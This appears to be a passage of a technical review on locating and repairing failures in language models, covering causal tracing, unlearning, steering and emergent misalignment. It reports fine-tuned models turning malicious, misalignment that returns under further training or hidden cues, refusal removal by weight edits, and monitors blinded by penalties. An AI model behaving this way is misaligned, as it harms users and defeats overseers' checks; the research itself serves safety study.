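Tracing does not seem to show where to edit, because facts with larger tracing effects at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

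The correlation is less striking than it looks, because ROME worked at almost every layer tested. Its average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. But the high scores are also evidence against the plan, because for many of the 652 facts the edits succeeded even though the tracing effect peaked well outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit. Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion with a second dataset, with GPT2-XL, and with a localisation method that sets activations to zero.

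Tracing and rewriting are also different tasks. Tracing restores a true answer on a scrambled input, while rewriting installs a false answer on a normal one. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing tasks, some closer to tracing.

| Editing task | Input | Aim of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing reversal | Normal | Give the answer the model gave when its subject was scrambled |
| Fact erasure | Normal | Make the true answer less likely |
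| Fact amplification | Normal | Make the true answer more likely |
| Fact forcing | Scrambled subject | Make the true answer more likely |

Across these tasks and four editing methods, the tracing effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variance once the layer was known. The link was strongest for fact forcing, which uses the same scrambled input as tracing but has little practical use. Fact erasure is the closest of these tasks to removing a failure, and there too it was better to ignore the tracing result and pick a layer that worked well on average.

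### How an edit can override what other layers do

Since every layer adds its output to the residual stream, an edit at one layer may outweigh the contributions of several others. Hase and colleagues hypothesize that many layers could store a given fact, and that only some happen to do so. They note that this seems to conflict with the finding that swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model.

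An example in *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) fits the idea of overriding. When asked where Elon Musk was born, the unedited model does not rank South Africa among its ten most likely next words until layer 39. After a ROME edit that changes the answer to Germany, "Germany" is already the most likely word at layer 24. If the edit had replaced the stored birthplace, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one. This is only one fact in one model, but it shows how an edit can produce the intended output by a process unlike ordinary recall.

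An edit at layer 6 therefore meets the repair standard if it changes the answer, carries over to paraphrases and leaves similar facts alone. It doesn't meet the scientific standard for showing that layer 6 held the fact, because the same reasoning would place the fact at nearly every other layer too. It also doesn't help an auditor, who needs to know whether the old answer is still available somewhere. Hase and colleagues still think tracing can show where the model carries information, but they distinguish that from the editor's question of where to intervene.

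Later work supports this view but suggests that the size of the mismatch depends on the model. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further studies in which tracing scores predicted editing success poorly, and proposes using gradients to choose which layer to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined two models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits kept working in layers whose tracing effect had declined. An engineer therefore has to try the edits to find out how well tracing predicts their success in a given model.

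### Detoxifying GPT2-XL at random layers

Rewriting a true fact only simulates fixing a failure. In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) studied a real failure in GPT2-XL, which often continues harmless-looking prompts with toxic text. They collected 1,298 such prompts, scrambled the most toxic phrase in each, and traced the toxic continuation mainly to the first six MLP layers.

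They then used a method based on MEMIT to teach the model a canned refusal, editing either the traced layers or layers picked at random. As a rough measure of the damage, they also recorded perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text.

| Layers edited | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One traced layer | 56.2% | 88.6 |
| One random layer (average) | 47.5% | 88.1 |
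| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers | 28.6% | 106.1 |

Editing random layers worked better in both comparisons, at about the same perplexity, but perplexity did not reflect all of the damage. Das and colleagues saw the text degenerate after random edits, and when they had GPT-3.5 rate a sample for coherence, edits at traced layers scored higher. Since incoherent text is rarely toxic, part of the drop to 28.6% may not be a repair. The result for several random layers may also be partly due to chance, because Das and colleagues describe only the single-layer figures as averages over repeated runs.

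Tracing was more useful for deleting the toxic continuation than for teaching a new one. Deletion makes the toxic word less likely without specifying a replacement. Deletion at traced layers removed slightly less toxicity than deletion at random early layers, but did much less damage, as measured by perplexity. On about 100 prompts, it left 22.3% of continuations toxic with a perplexity of 102.4, compared with 19.4% and 125.9 at random early layers.

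Whether the random layers meet the repair standard therefore depends on how the debugger defines wanted behaviour. They pass if the only requirement is a limit on perplexity, but may fail if the text must also make sense. A scientist would reject them as an explanation because nobody has described a mechanism in them that could be used to make predictions. The explanation based on early layers did imply that edits would work best there, but this was wrong for teaching a refusal. An auditor could not accept either set of layers, because Das and colleagues did not test the edits beyond the prompts they were made for.

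### When the location of a repair matters

In the experiments so far, an edit counted as successful if it changed the answer to one prompt or close variants of it. Guo, Syed and colleagues argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) that this test hides the value of knowing where a fact comes from. In their account, certain MLP layers look a fact up and add it to the residual stream, and later components extract it and turn it into an answer. Methods that measure effects on the output, such as causal tracing, tend to pick out the extraction components. Editing those components can block one way of answering while leaving the fact in the stream for other components to use.

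They tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using a dataset of athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup layers, they trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict an athlete's sport from the model's activations, and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then retrained only the chosen components to make the model give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. For comparison, they also retrained components chosen by causal tracing, randomly chosen components, and the whole model. Except when they retrained the whole model, each edit could change the same number of parameters.

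When the questions changed to multiple choice, models edited at the lookup layers gave the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than models edited elsewhere. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the original sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts after edits at traced components, but only about 20% after edits at lookup layers. After edits at traced components, probes also still predicted the original sport from early layers with almost perfect accuracy.

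The advantage varied between tasks. When Guo and colleagues replaced a whole sport with golf, most choices of component did about equally well. The relearning figures come only from the task with selected athletes, since relearning in the other tasks was either too easy or too hard to separate the methods. Their results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Edits at components chosen for their effect on the output often did no better than training the whole model, so the advantage came from the different kind of localisation.

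A debugger whose failing inputs all have the original wording could accept either edit. If the failing inputs include multiple-choice questions, the edit at traced components doesn't meet even the repair standard. An auditor concerned about further training would reject both edits, though the lookup edit comes closer to passing. The experiment gives a scientist good reason to take the lookup account seriously, because that account predicted which edits would carry over to a new format.

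#### Knowledge planted at known weights

Guo and colleagues had to infer where the models looked facts up. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They further trained two OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on text that included personal details of 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of a pool containing most of the model's weights. When the training text was about someone in a group, only that group's weights could change. The task was then to make the model forget people from three groups and remember people from the other three.

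They measured whether each method of forgetting changed the weights that held the unwanted details. They used the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from that set shows more sign of targeted change than one from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. For removing email addresses from the smaller model, SimNPO, the most precise of three existing methods, scored 0.515. An "oracle" method that was given the right weights scored 0.915.

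SimNPO nevertheless suppressed the addresses almost as well as the oracle, though it reduced the model's general ability slightly more. This is the clearest case here of a repair that succeeds away from the source, because Boglioni and colleagues know where the source is. SimNPO's repair proved weaker than the oracle's when they trained the repaired models on other people's details and prompted them 200 times about each of 100 people the models should have forgotten. Models repaired with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, the two methods that try to locate knowledge before editing, leaked many of the addresses. The SimNPO model leaked fewer, and the oracle model leaked the fewest.

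SimNPO meets the repair standard for email addresses but fails the audit standard, because the addresses can come back from weights that it hardly targeted. The evidence that precision caused the difference between SimNPO and the oracle is incomplete. The two train towards different objectives, so they differ in more than location. They were also equally resistant to the return of numerical details such as phone numbers. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that in an ordinary model, knowledge may not be stored in any small set of weights that a method could target.

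Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, give a direct reason to doubt that the storage site is the best place to edit. They also planted facts through known sets of parameters, and their localisation score identified the right set with an AUC of 0.981. Yet the set that stored a fact was the better place to edit for only 17 of 36 facts. Editing through LoRA, a technique that trains small matrices added to the network, gave the better result for 35 of the 36, so it must have done so for at least 18 facts that the model stored elsewhere.

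The best place also depended on how they edited. When they chose equally large sets of weights for SimNPO and for a related method called NPO, only about 14% of the weights in either set were in both. They therefore rank weights by the predicted effect of the planned update, using a score of the form

(predicted forgetting − predicted damage) / unspecific change.

One method started from this ranking and revised it during training when a short trial favoured a change. On the LACUNA models, it did better on average than rival selection methods in all six comparisons under NPO and SimNPO, but results were mixed under a third training objective.

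These findings conflict with LACUNA less than they seem to. Qian and colleagues score a repair by how much the model forgets minus the collateral damage, which is essentially the repair standard. Boglioni and colleagues and Guo and colleagues found that location helped most clearly when they tried to bring the knowledge back. Someone debugging a model can therefore choose where to edit by trying out updates, but someone who needs the knowledge to be gone has reason to look for its source. The next section covers how often failures return under further training.

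### Reading a behaviour and changing it

A direction in the activations can also reveal a failure without giving any control over it. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, answers questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model makes up an answer about 70% of the time. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe on its activations separated 50 questions about invented things from 50 about real ones with an AUC of 1.000.

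Such a probe might only be detecting odd-looking names. Galeone and colleagues point out that the activations also distinguish obscure real things from well-known ones, with an AUC of 0.993 for a single attention head. This suggests that the model represents how familiar something is, although the wording could still contribute to the result.

Two directions detected invented things. One was the average activation for invented things minus the average for real things. The other was read from the model's output weights by contrasting cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The". A separate direction, for producing refusals, came from words such as "cannot". The cosine between the cautious-word direction and the refusal direction was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees.

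Steering with the detectors worked poorly. Adding the difference between the averages made the model refuse less often and make up more answers. Adding the cautious-word direction cut made-up answers from about 70% to 40%. When the researchers amplified a latent that was active on unfamiliar names, by up to 50 times, refusals did not change.

The steering results are better evidence than the angle. Two unrelated directions in a space with 2,304 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, so 83 degrees is not surprising by itself. Galeone and colleagues also studied whether the model wraps its output in code-formatting marks, a behaviour that a single direction controls completely. A detector for that behaviour, built from activations, was nearly perpendicular to the controlling direction, so they warn against using the angle to predict whether a behaviour can be steered. They found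 it more useful to test whether the controlling direction also detects the behaviour. The formatting direction did so almost perfectly, but the refusal direction separated real from invented things with an AUC of only about 0.7.

Steering with a mixture of the detection and refusal directions did better. The researchers rotated the cautious-word detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction and tested it on 115 new questions. Refusals rose from 40% to 73% for obviously invented things and from 13% to 60% for plausible invented ones, with one wrong refusal among 55 questions about real things. This shows that steering can work, but not that the rotation helped, because on these questions they compared the rotated direction only with no steering. In an earlier trial on 20 invented things, the model refused 17 times with the unrotated detector and 18 times with the rotated one.

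The difference between the averages fails as a repair because it makes the failure worse. The rotated direction may be acceptable if the debugger can tolerate the made-up answers that remain. A scientist can accept the detectors as evidence of what the model represents, but not as an explanation of why it invents answers, because in one example, deleting the cautious-word direction's component from the stream left the predicted next word essentially unchanged. An auditor would accept neither the detectors nor the refusal direction. Llama-3.2-1B refused questions about invented things every time, even though the two directions are also nearly perpendicular in that model, so there must be some path from recognition to refusal that these directions don't capture.

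### When a repair passes over a cause

So far, repairs have worked at places that weren't the source of the behaviour. Sometimes a component does drive the failure, but the debugger leaves it alone because wanted behaviour also depends on it.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, build this choice into their method. They studied medical models that answer questions about scans and other images. Sometimes a misleading sentence in the prompt overrides what the image shows. At other times, the model gives a diagnosis even though the relevant part of the image is blacked out, when it should answer "unknown". For each failure, the method removes attention heads one at a time and selects

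{heads whose removal reduces the failure by more than τ_s and lowers accuracy on normal inputs by less than τ_d}.

This is the repair standard applied to single heads, with τ_d in the role of the limit on lost wanted behaviour.

In Hulu-Med 4B, which has 1,152 heads, the method selected six that made the model follow misleading text. With those six removed, the model followed a misleading sentence placed before the question 14.4% of the time, down from 44.6%. Removing six random heads lowered the rate only to 40.8%.

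To see what the second condition costs, Zhu and colleagues also chose the same number of heads purely by their effect on the failure.

| Result after removal | Largest effect only | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B follows misleading text (44.6% before) | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| Hulu-Med 4B goes from right to wrong on misleading prompts | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| InternVL3.5 4B answers "unknown" on masked images (22.6% before) | 61.3% | 32.3% |
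| InternVL3.5 4B goes from "unknown" to a diagnosis on masked images | 21.6% | 0% |

For Hulu-Med, skipping the strongest heads left about twice as many failures but slightly reduced errors. The trade-off was much sharper for InternVL3.5. Removing its strongest heads made it answer "unknown" far more often overall, but also made it give diagnoses in nearly all the cases where it had previously withheld them. Selecting heads by both conditions avoided this but gained only about ten percentage points. Most of the rates for InternVL3.5 are multiples of 1/31, which suggests a very small test set, so the gain may amount to three images.

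The selected heads also mattered more to normal performance than removing them one at a time had suggested. When Zhu and colleagues removed all six of the heads that made Hulu-Med diagnose masked images, its accuracy on normal images fell to 90.7%, from 100% on a set limited to images the model had got right. The heads may back each other up, like the inputs to an OR gate, so that removing any one of them does little harm. Anyone debugging a model should therefore measure again how much wanted behaviour is lost after removing the whole set.

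The heads the method selects also depend on its thresholds. In a test of four settings for misleading text in Hulu-Med, the number of selected heads ranged from 2 to 31. The thresholds reflect how much damage the user will accept, and nothing about the network makes one setting correct.

With suitable limits, the selected heads meet the repair standard, but they don't meet the audit standard because Zhu and colleagues deliberately left out heads that contribute to the failure. An adversary could also exploit a gap in the repair. When the misleading sentence came just before the answer, removing the six heads only reduced how often Hulu-Med followed it from 98.2% to 70.3%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that text in this position reaches the output by a shorter path outside the selected heads.

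A scientist can still learn something about the mechanism from the selected heads. With them removed, one probe could still detect that the text contradicted the image, but a second probe became much worse at predicting whether the model would follow the text. This suggests that the heads help turn a contradiction the model has already encoded into a wrong answer. A full account would also have to include the heads that failed the second condition, because a head that supports correct diagnoses may also be one of the strongest causes of wrong ones.

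## What can a successful repair leave behind?

A debugger can make a failure disappear by constraining components that control it, but the network may still be able to fail in the same way through other components. In the most closely studied example, language models become malicious after training on a small amount of bad advice. Researchers suppressed nearly all of this misbehaviour by constraining 20 latents, but it came back when training continued under the same constraint.

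### Emergent misalignment

Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small dataset for a particular job. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad misbehaviour after fine-tuning on narrow harmful data is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (not the Wang team that studied the indirect-object task) produced the same effect with wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, for example, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

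They looked for the components involved by comparing the model's activations before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents at a middle layer. They took the 1,000 latents whose activation had risen most on 44 test prompts, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, which is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Most of the other nine latents related to sarcasm or fiction.

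Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because this makes the training answers more likely. On this account, the model also takes on the rest of those characters' behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a sarcasm latent did produce factual errors. A debugger who scored only illegal recommendations could therefore block the toxic persona latent and miss the sarcasm latent.

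### Blocking 20 latents during fine-tuning

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent emergent misalignment by holding such latents in place while a model learns. They mainly used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The goal was for the model to learn to give bad financial advice without becoming malicious elsewhere. Nobody would want such a model, but the test is demanding because the repair has to separate two closely related kinds of bad behaviour.

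They chose the latents in three stages, from about 131,000 at the output of layer 20. The first stage compared the original, or base, model with a version that ordinary fine-tuning had already made misaligned. For each latent k, they calculated

Δ_k = average activation in the misaligned model − average activation in the base model

on 44 prompts, and kept the 250 latents that rose most and the 250 that fell most.

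A latent can shift during fine-tuning without affecting behaviour, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu next tested each candidate by steering. In the base model, they pushed the latent in the direction it had shifted to see whether this induced misalignment. In the misaligned model, they pushed it in the opposite direction to see whether this repaired the misalignment. They kept the latents that did best on the two tests combined, up to 40 rising and 40 falling.

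In the last stage, they tried a range of steering strengths for each remaining latent and found the greatest strength at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They then scored it at that strength:

score(k) = misalignment induced in the base model + misalignment removed from the misaligned model.

To choose K, the set of latents used in the main experiments, they required each latent to show some of both effects, ranked the latents only by how much misalignment they removed, and took the top 20. They report no meaningful difference in performance between the two rules. This ranking is close to the repair standard, since it favours latents whose adjustment removes the most failure with limited loss of coherence.

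They then fine-tuned the base model again from the start, this time with a penalty on changes in K. Let K⁺ be the latents in K that had risen and K⁻ those that had fallen. Let z_k be a latent's activation in the model under training, and b_k its activation in a frozen copy of the base model that processes the same text. The penalty is

L_block = average over answer tokens of [ Σ over K⁺ of max(0, z_k − b_k)² + Σ over K⁻ of max(0, b_k − z_k)² ],

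and training minimises

L_total = L_SFT + λ L_block,

where L_SFT is the ordinary loss for imitating the training answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is one-sided. A latent in K⁺ can fall below its base value at no cost, and costs something only when it rises above it.

After one epoch (a single pass through the training data), they tested the models on 29 prompts they had not used to choose the latents.

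| Penalty strength λ | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | Baseline |
| 1,000 | 21% | Negligible change |
| 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% |

The latents found using financial advice also worked when the model was trained on other harmful datasets. At λ = 13,000, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six domains. Incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the narrow tasks fell by a relative 4.14%.

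Penalising 20 random latents did not reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 with the largest activation shifts reduced it only partly, so the steering tests improved the selection. Misalignment also fell sharply once the set had about 13 latents, but blocking only the three that took it from 10 to 13 had a weak effect. This would be expected if several latents can partly substitute for one another, like the inputs to an OR gate.

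K meets the repair standard for a developer who accepts these drawbacks. Even after one epoch, though, it was doubtful that K would meet the audit standard. At λ = 1,000, training had driven the penalty close to zero, but a fifth of the answers were still misaligned.

### How the misalignment came back

When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. At λ = 3,000, it reached about 32% after two epochs. The penalty term stayed near zero, which suggests that the 20 latents had not become active again. This evidence is indirect because the penalty measures the latents on financial training answers, not on the prompts that revealed the misalignment.

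Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations. The latents might have changed their meaning during training, so that holding them in place no longer had the same effect. The layers after layer 20 might have learned to produce misaligned answers from the constrained activations. Or the layers up to layer 20 might have learned to carry the same signal in directions that K didn't cover.

They think a change in the latents' meaning is the least likely main cause. Earlier studies found that many latents keep their function when developers turn a base model into a chat model, and the sparse autoencoder still reconstructed the layer-20 activations accurately after the longer training. The reconstruction test is weak evidence, because latents can describe the activations accurately even if some of the latents now play a different role.

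To test for a bypass in the later layers, they froze layers 21 to 32 and trained only the earlier ones. The penalty acts on layer 20, so it can't directly influence any weights after that layer. In the one-epoch experiments, freezing the later layers had improved the repair, with misalignment falling from 38% to 3% and incoherence staying near its usual level. In the longer runs, misalignment returned even with these layers frozen. Its return therefore doesn't depend on changes in the later layers, although such changes may contribute when those layers are trained.

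Activation patching also pointed to the earlier layers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu took the model from the two-epoch run and replaced some of its activations with the base model's. This is noising, with misalignment as the behaviour. When they patched only the prompt tokens, one layer at a time, patching early layers reduced misalignment more than patching late ones. They treat this as weak but consistent evidence. When they patched the output of layer 20 at every generated token, misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherent answers and 2% refusals. The later layers kept their weights, so they cannot produce the misalignment by themselves. But the patch replaced the whole activation vector, so it doesn't show which directions carried the signal.

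To find those directions, they repeated the three-stage search on the two-epoch model. It found 20 latents at layer 20 with an average score of 14%, compared with 24% for the original set. Misalignment could therefore still be controlled at that layer, with about 60% of the original steering capacity.

Finally, they repeated the longer training while blocking 100 latents, drawn from both the original search and the new one. Misalignment was consistently lower than with the original 20, but it did not disappear. The improvement doesn't show that the new search had found the route responsible, because the set was also five times as large. In one-epoch tests with 15 different sets, larger sets generally reduced misalignment more, and it made little difference which model the latents came from. A debugger also can't keep adding latents indefinitely, because large sets tended to weaken performance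 on the narrow task and a strong penalty on a large set could destabilise training.

In rerouting, a behaviour returns through other components when a model is trained further with the original ones constrained. This differs from self-repair, in which other components compensate for an ablation without any training. Ustaomeroglu and Qu have good evidence that rerouting happened at or before layer 20, but they have not traced the new route from the prompt to the answer.

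The verdict on K therefore depends on which of the three standards is used. A debugger who stops after one epoch has a useful repair, but an auditor whose claim covers further training has a counterexample to that claim. A scientist can still predict that these latents affect misalignment across several domains, but must give up the idea that misalignment requires them to shift.

### Weakened latents, and a repair that backfired

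Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment by weakening components that normally prevent it. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the latents whose activation had fallen most in misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Many related to answering questions or giving advice. The one that fell most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, is especially active at the marker that opens each assistant message. Steering it back up reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model tested, with incoherence also below 1%.

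Many of the latents that could repair the misaligned models could do little to make the original model misaligned. OpenAI therefore describes them as protective features and the toxic persona latents as active drivers. A debugger who searched only for components that produce the failure could miss one of the best places to repair it. The set K in BLOCK-EM included both rising and falling latents, and penalising both worked better than penalising either kind alone.

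A direction that helps repair a finished model can have the opposite effect during training. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, studied Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They defined a persona direction as the average activation on misaligned answers minus the average on aligned ones. In a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, ablating this direction in the most effective band of layers reduced misaligned answers from 21.4% to 9.8%, while ablating a random direction left the rate near 22%. Ablating the persona direction in all layers reduced the rate to 3.1% but made more answers incoherent.

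They then fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters on the same medical advice while steering its activations away from the persona direction. Misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%, on average over three training runs. Steering with random directions of the same size gave rates between 15.5% and 19.4%, so the increase was specific to the persona direction. Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that the steering takes away something that helps the model fit the bad advice, so training overcompensates by building up more of it.

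Removing the direction during training did help in another experiment. Drake and Eberstadt used LoRA to fine-tune the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code, ablating the persona direction throughout training but not during the test. The model gave misaligned answers 1.6% of the time, compared with 4.4% when they ablated a random direction instead, though they ran each version only once. They conclude that removal works when the persona is a shortcut for learning a covertly harmful task, such as writing insecure code, and can backfire when the training data are openly harmful.

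Differences in model size and fine-tuning method between the experiments could also explain the result. The interventions also affect training differently. A model can offset a fixed push away from a direction by producing more of that direction, but it can't offset complete deletion this way. BLOCK-EM used a third kind of constraint, a penalty, and reduced misalignment from both bad health advice and bad financial advice. The Qwen2.5 result therefore points to a risk in one way of applying a repair, but doesn't show that all constraints on a persona direction make openly harmful data more dangerous.

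The direction that repairs a model may depend on its training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) took a direction from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct trained on insecure code and ablated it in a version trained on bad medical advice. Misalignment increased, although ablating the medical model's own direction reduced it. Drake and Eberstadt also found that the direction from insecure code did not repair their medical model. Someone debugging one misaligned model can use that model's own direction. For a scientist, these results weaken the claim that emergent misalignment has a single mechanism, even though the latents in BLOCK-EM transferred well between datasets.

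### Components that change roles in ordinary training

A list of responsible components can also go out of date when nobody constrains them. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues followed the circuits for several tasks while they fine-tuned Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B. They measured how far a circuit had moved by

circuit distance = Σ over connections of |I_before − I_after|,

where I is a connection's effect on the output when they patch it. Connections involving attention changed much more than those involving MLP layers. On a task about gender that the model already got more than 85% right, fine-tuning still replaced many of the important components.

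They then tested whether the starting circuit could help choose which parts of a model to train. They picked 800 components from the arithmetic circuit, froze everything else, and fine-tuned the model on arithmetic while trying to preserve its ability to answer science questions. This worked better than training the whole model, but no better than training 800 randomly chosen components. The benefit therefore seems to have come from training fewer components, whichever they were.

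The result depended on the circuit's size and when it was found. A larger starting circuit outperformed a random choice, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its including more of the components that would matter later. A circuit found after a trial run of unrestricted fine-tuning also gave clearly better results on arithmetic. This shows that location can be informative, but choosing it this way isn't yet practical, because the developer has to complete the training once to find out where to train.

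Chen and colleagues suggest that localisation has looked more successful in work on factual knowledge because much of that knowledge is in MLP layers, which change less. Their own results modestly support this. When they made a model forget hazardous biology, training the starting circuit scored 73.6% for forgetting, and training random components scored 71.6%. When they made it forget how to continue repeated patterns, which relies more on attention, the scores were 95.5% and 95.2%.

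Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, tested directly whether an edit survives ordinary fine-tuning. They worked with five models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and removed the direction d associated with refusing harmful requests. They did this by editing every weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

W_edited = W − d dᵀW.

After this edit, the matrix can no longer write along d. In two of the models, the edit removed only part of the direction. It reduced refusals from 90% to 6% of answers to harmful requests. Few developers would want to remove refusals, but they are easy to count.

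They next fine-tuned the edited models on a general collection of instructions and answers, of which they estimate that about 0.1% were refusals. Refusals rose again to 61%. To see whether training had reversed the edit, they calculated

ρ = (‖dᵀW_tuned‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖) / (‖dᵀW_original‖ − ‖dᵀW_edited‖),

which is 0 if the edit is intact and 1 if training has restored the original strength along d. The average was 0.004, so the behaviour had largely returned while 99.6% of the edit remained. Glass and colleagues think the models may have used circuits for refusal that they already had. The size of the change doesn't settle this, because even a small new contribution along d might have a large effect.

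The edit lasted much better in a separate experiment with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a scoring model rates highly. Refusals stayed at 7%. The two experiments used different data and settings, so they don't show that reinforcement learning is safer for such edits. Glass and colleagues attribute the difference to how strongly the training worked against the edit, since the reinforcement learning data contained no refusals for the model to copy.

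The second edit, which made answers shorter, partly supports this explanation. The general instruction data had few examples that pushed towards longer answers, and the edit survived fine-tuning in all three Llama models. But Qwen3-14B lost most of the effect and SOLAR-10.7B lost all of it. A developer can't tell that a repair will last just by checking that the new training data contain few examples that work against it.

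### Routes already present and routes created later

A failure that returns after a repair may have used a route that was there all along, or one that later training created. An auditor needs to separate these cases, because they correspond to different claims. For a frozen model, the audit standard concerns only the weights θ that the repaired model has now. A claim that also covers further training is much larger:

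for every set of weights θ′ that training of a stated kind can reach from θ, no set of components outside S can produce the failure on any input in X,

where S is again the set of components blamed and X the stated class of inputs.

Tests of the model with weights θ can refute the claim about the frozen model. They can't establish the larger claim unless the auditor also knows something about how training will change the weights, which depends on the data, the method and the length of training. An auditor who examined only the frozen model should therefore be responsible only for routes already present, not for any that someone else's training may create.

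Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, give examples in which a model fails after an apparently successful repair, with no further change to its weights. In one, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code diluted with ordinary helpful conversations. On the usual test questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. But when they told a model trained on only 20% insecure code to format its answers as a Python string, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned.

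The cue can be unrelated to code. GPT-4o was also trained on recipes, 20% of which were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

Repairs that use further training on good examples have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues reduced GPT-4o's emergent misalignment to 0.1% with 35 training steps on secure code, and to 0.5% with as many on good health advice. The model trained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code, so its repair had mainly stopped the misbehaviour from spreading beyond code. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned misaligned models on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models could then pass the standard tests, but still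 gave misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the insecure code data.

The speed of such repairs can also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few aligned examples seemed to erase misalignment almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. With lengths matched, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

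Dubiński and colleagues tested behaviour and did not identify the components involved. The cue may activate the same persona latents that produce misalignment elsewhere, in which case a debugger could have blamed the right components but tested too few inputs. It may also activate other latents. Either way, an auditor could in principle have found the failure in the frozen model by including the cue in X.

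The two-epoch BLOCK-EM model is harder to classify. The weights changed between the successful test and the return of misalignment, so an auditor of the one-epoch model could not have observed the later rate. But the one-epoch model probably still had other routes to misalignment, because some misalignment remained at every penalty strength reported. Further training may have strengthened a weak existing route rather than created a new one. To find out, an investigator would have to trace the route in the two-epoch model and test the same components in the one-epoch model.

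### When the debugger's fix is good enough

A debugger can reply that a repair only has to hold under the conditions in which people will use the model. If a developer stops fine-tuning after one epoch, tests the result and releases it with fixed weights, misalignment that would have appeared in a second epoch does no harm. The same goes for a route that only unusual inputs can activate, if those inputs don't occur in use and would do little harm if they did. In such cases, asking for a complete list of routes would delay a useful fix for little benefit.

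The reply fails when the debugger has described the conditions of use too narrowly. Programmers will often ask a coding assistant to format text as code, so a repair that fails on those requests doesn't even meet the repair standard. And if a developer releases the weights or lets customers fine-tune the model, further training is part of normal use. Glass and colleagues trained the edited models further on data that wasn't designed to undo the edit, and refusals returned in all five.

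A developer who controls later training can still rely on the repair if someone retests the model after each round, as Glass and colleagues recommend. Those tests have to cover the model's answers, not only the components that the debugger originally blamed. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent can give early warning. It became more active when only 5% of the training data were bad, before their tests detected any misalignment. But once training includes a penalty that suppresses such latents, low activity is no longer good evidence that the model is safe. In the two-epoch BLOCK-EM run, the penalty stayed near zero while about a third of the answers were misaligned.

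## Should components that were idle or opposed the failure be named?

A component that was idle when a network failed did not cause that failure, but it may be able to cause a later one. A component that worked against the failure did not cause it either, and removing it could make the failure worse. A debugger can often leave both off the list of components to blame, but an auditor has reason to name them, provided the list keeps them apart from the components that caused the failure.

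### Scoring what did cause an output

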